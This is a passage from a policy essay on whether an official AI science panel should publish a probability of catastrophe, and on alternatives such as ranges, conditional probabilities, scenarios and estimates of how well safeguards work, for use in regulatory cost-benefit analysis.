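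The figure could also describe outdated models by the time a rule is final. An agency can easily take more than a year to get from a first draft to a final rule, and AI models can improve substantially in that time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By July 2026, the best score was 88%, according to the UN panel. On CyberGym, where AI agents have to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

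Findings about danger can become outdated just as fast. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, since the developers didn't show that their models would help. But a probability based on the exercise would have needed review within about a year.

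A panel could give its figure an expiry date, or tie it to what models can do. It might estimate a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe while no model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided, and 0.5% once one can. An agency could then update its analysis when a test showed that a model had this ability, without waiting for the next report. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans thematic briefs between annual reports, the next of which will inform a meeting in May 2027.

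Supporters of an official figure can point out that people already misuse survey results in these ways, and that most surveys define catastrophe more loosely than a panel would. This is a good reply if the official figure would replace the surveys. If people kept citing the surveys, the panel would only add another number, one that courts and ministers would take more seriously.

### Other things a panel could publish

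An agency might get more help from a different kind of estimate.

| Output | What the agency gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Range for the baseline probability | Upper and lower limits on the expected loss | Effect of the rule |
| Conditional probabilities along a pathway | The step where a rule would act, and how much depends on it | Probabilities for steps without evidence |
| Effectiveness of particular safeguards | Share of the risk that a rule might remove | Baseline probability |
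| Scenarios with losses | Size of the loss | Baseline probability and effect of the rule |

Publishing a range would be the smallest change for the two bodies, because they already publish ranges for other quantities. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing AI developers need to reach the same performance falls by a factor of about three each year, but that the true factor could be anywhere from two to six. With a similar range for the probability of catastrophe, an agency could reject an expensive rule whose costs exceeded its benefits even at the top of the range. In the example, however, the official is also uncertain how effective the $10 billion rule would be, so a range would settle the decision only if it lay entirely below 0.5% or entirely above 10%.

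Conditional probabilities would show where people disagree. The UN panel reports a survey of economists, AI researchers and others on US productivity growth. The median forecast for 2030 was about 1.2% a year, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same AI progress, so agreeing on how fast AI will advance would not have narrowed it much. The same may be true of forecasts of catastrophe. The panel could still ask about particular steps, such as the chance that terrorists would succeed if they tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help. It might have to leave that probability blank for now, since Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how far material barriers still stop such people.

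A more basic difficulty, according to Carpenter and colleagues, is that nobody can yet list the AI catastrophes whose probabilities analysts would estimate. They point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count harm from drugs. A panel could start similar work on AI by defining a set of catastrophes that don't overlap. Forecasters, insurers and agencies would then at least be estimating probabilities for the same events, even if the panel never gave any itself.

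The panel could also write scenarios and leave insurers to estimate the losses, as they do in the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. This would expose the panel to little criticism, because it would not have to say how likely each scenario was. But it would do little for an agency whose main problem is estimating the probability. If the insurers raised their loss estimate from $10 trillion to $20 trillion, the $10 billion rule would have to cut the annual probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 to break even, and nobody would know whether it could.

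### Estimating how well safeguards work

Estimates of how well safeguards work would help an agency most. In the example, the official couldn't decide if the baseline probability of catastrophe was between 0.5% and 10%, because she thought the rule might remove from 1% to 20% of the risk. If a panel narrowed that reduction to between 8% and 12%, she would be undecided only for baselines between about 0.8% and 1.3%. Estimates of this kind would also let her rank two rules against the same catastrophe without knowing its probability, as security analysts could with cockpit doors and air marshals.

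The baseline affects the calculation just as much, but safeguards are the better place to start because researchers can test them now. The UN panel reports attacks on widely used coding agents that succeeded up to 84% of the time, and a researcher could repeat such attacks with a new safeguard in place.

Suppose the safeguard halved the success rate of each attack in tests, from 84% to 42%. If an attacker could try five times and each attempt was independent, his chance of succeeding at least once would fall only from almost 100% to 93%. An agency that recorded the risk as halved would badly overstate the benefit. A panel of specialists would be more likely than an agency economist to notice this, which is a good reason to have the panel estimate the safeguard's effect on the pathway as well as report the test results.

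A rule's effect is also harder to estimate than a safeguard's, because companies may comply badly or may already use the safeguard. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness, and it plans a brief on how to evaluate them. A first estimate of a rule's effect might therefore have a range as wide as the official's 1% to 20%.

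This work would take a panel more effort than writing scenarios. It would need access to models and test results, and the UN panel says that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. If developers shared only their better results, the official panel would overestimate how well their safeguards work. A company whose safeguard did badly would have the same reason to attack the panel that Monsanto had to attack IARC. And a finding that one safeguard removes ten times as much risk as another would sound like advice to require the more effective one, even if the panel rightly left the agency to weigh the costs.

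A baseline probability would be even riskier for the panel's reputation, because its members would have much less evidence to defend it. If they publish one anyway, a range for a precisely defined event, with every member's answer, would be more useful than a single agreed number. Publishing every answer would also fit the UN panel's duty to document disagreement better than its practice of waiting for consensus does. Governments don't approve either body's text line by line, so they couldn't weaken the figure the way they have weakened IPCC summaries. But no government would have endorsed the figure either, so an administration that disliked it could more easily tell its agencies to use another.
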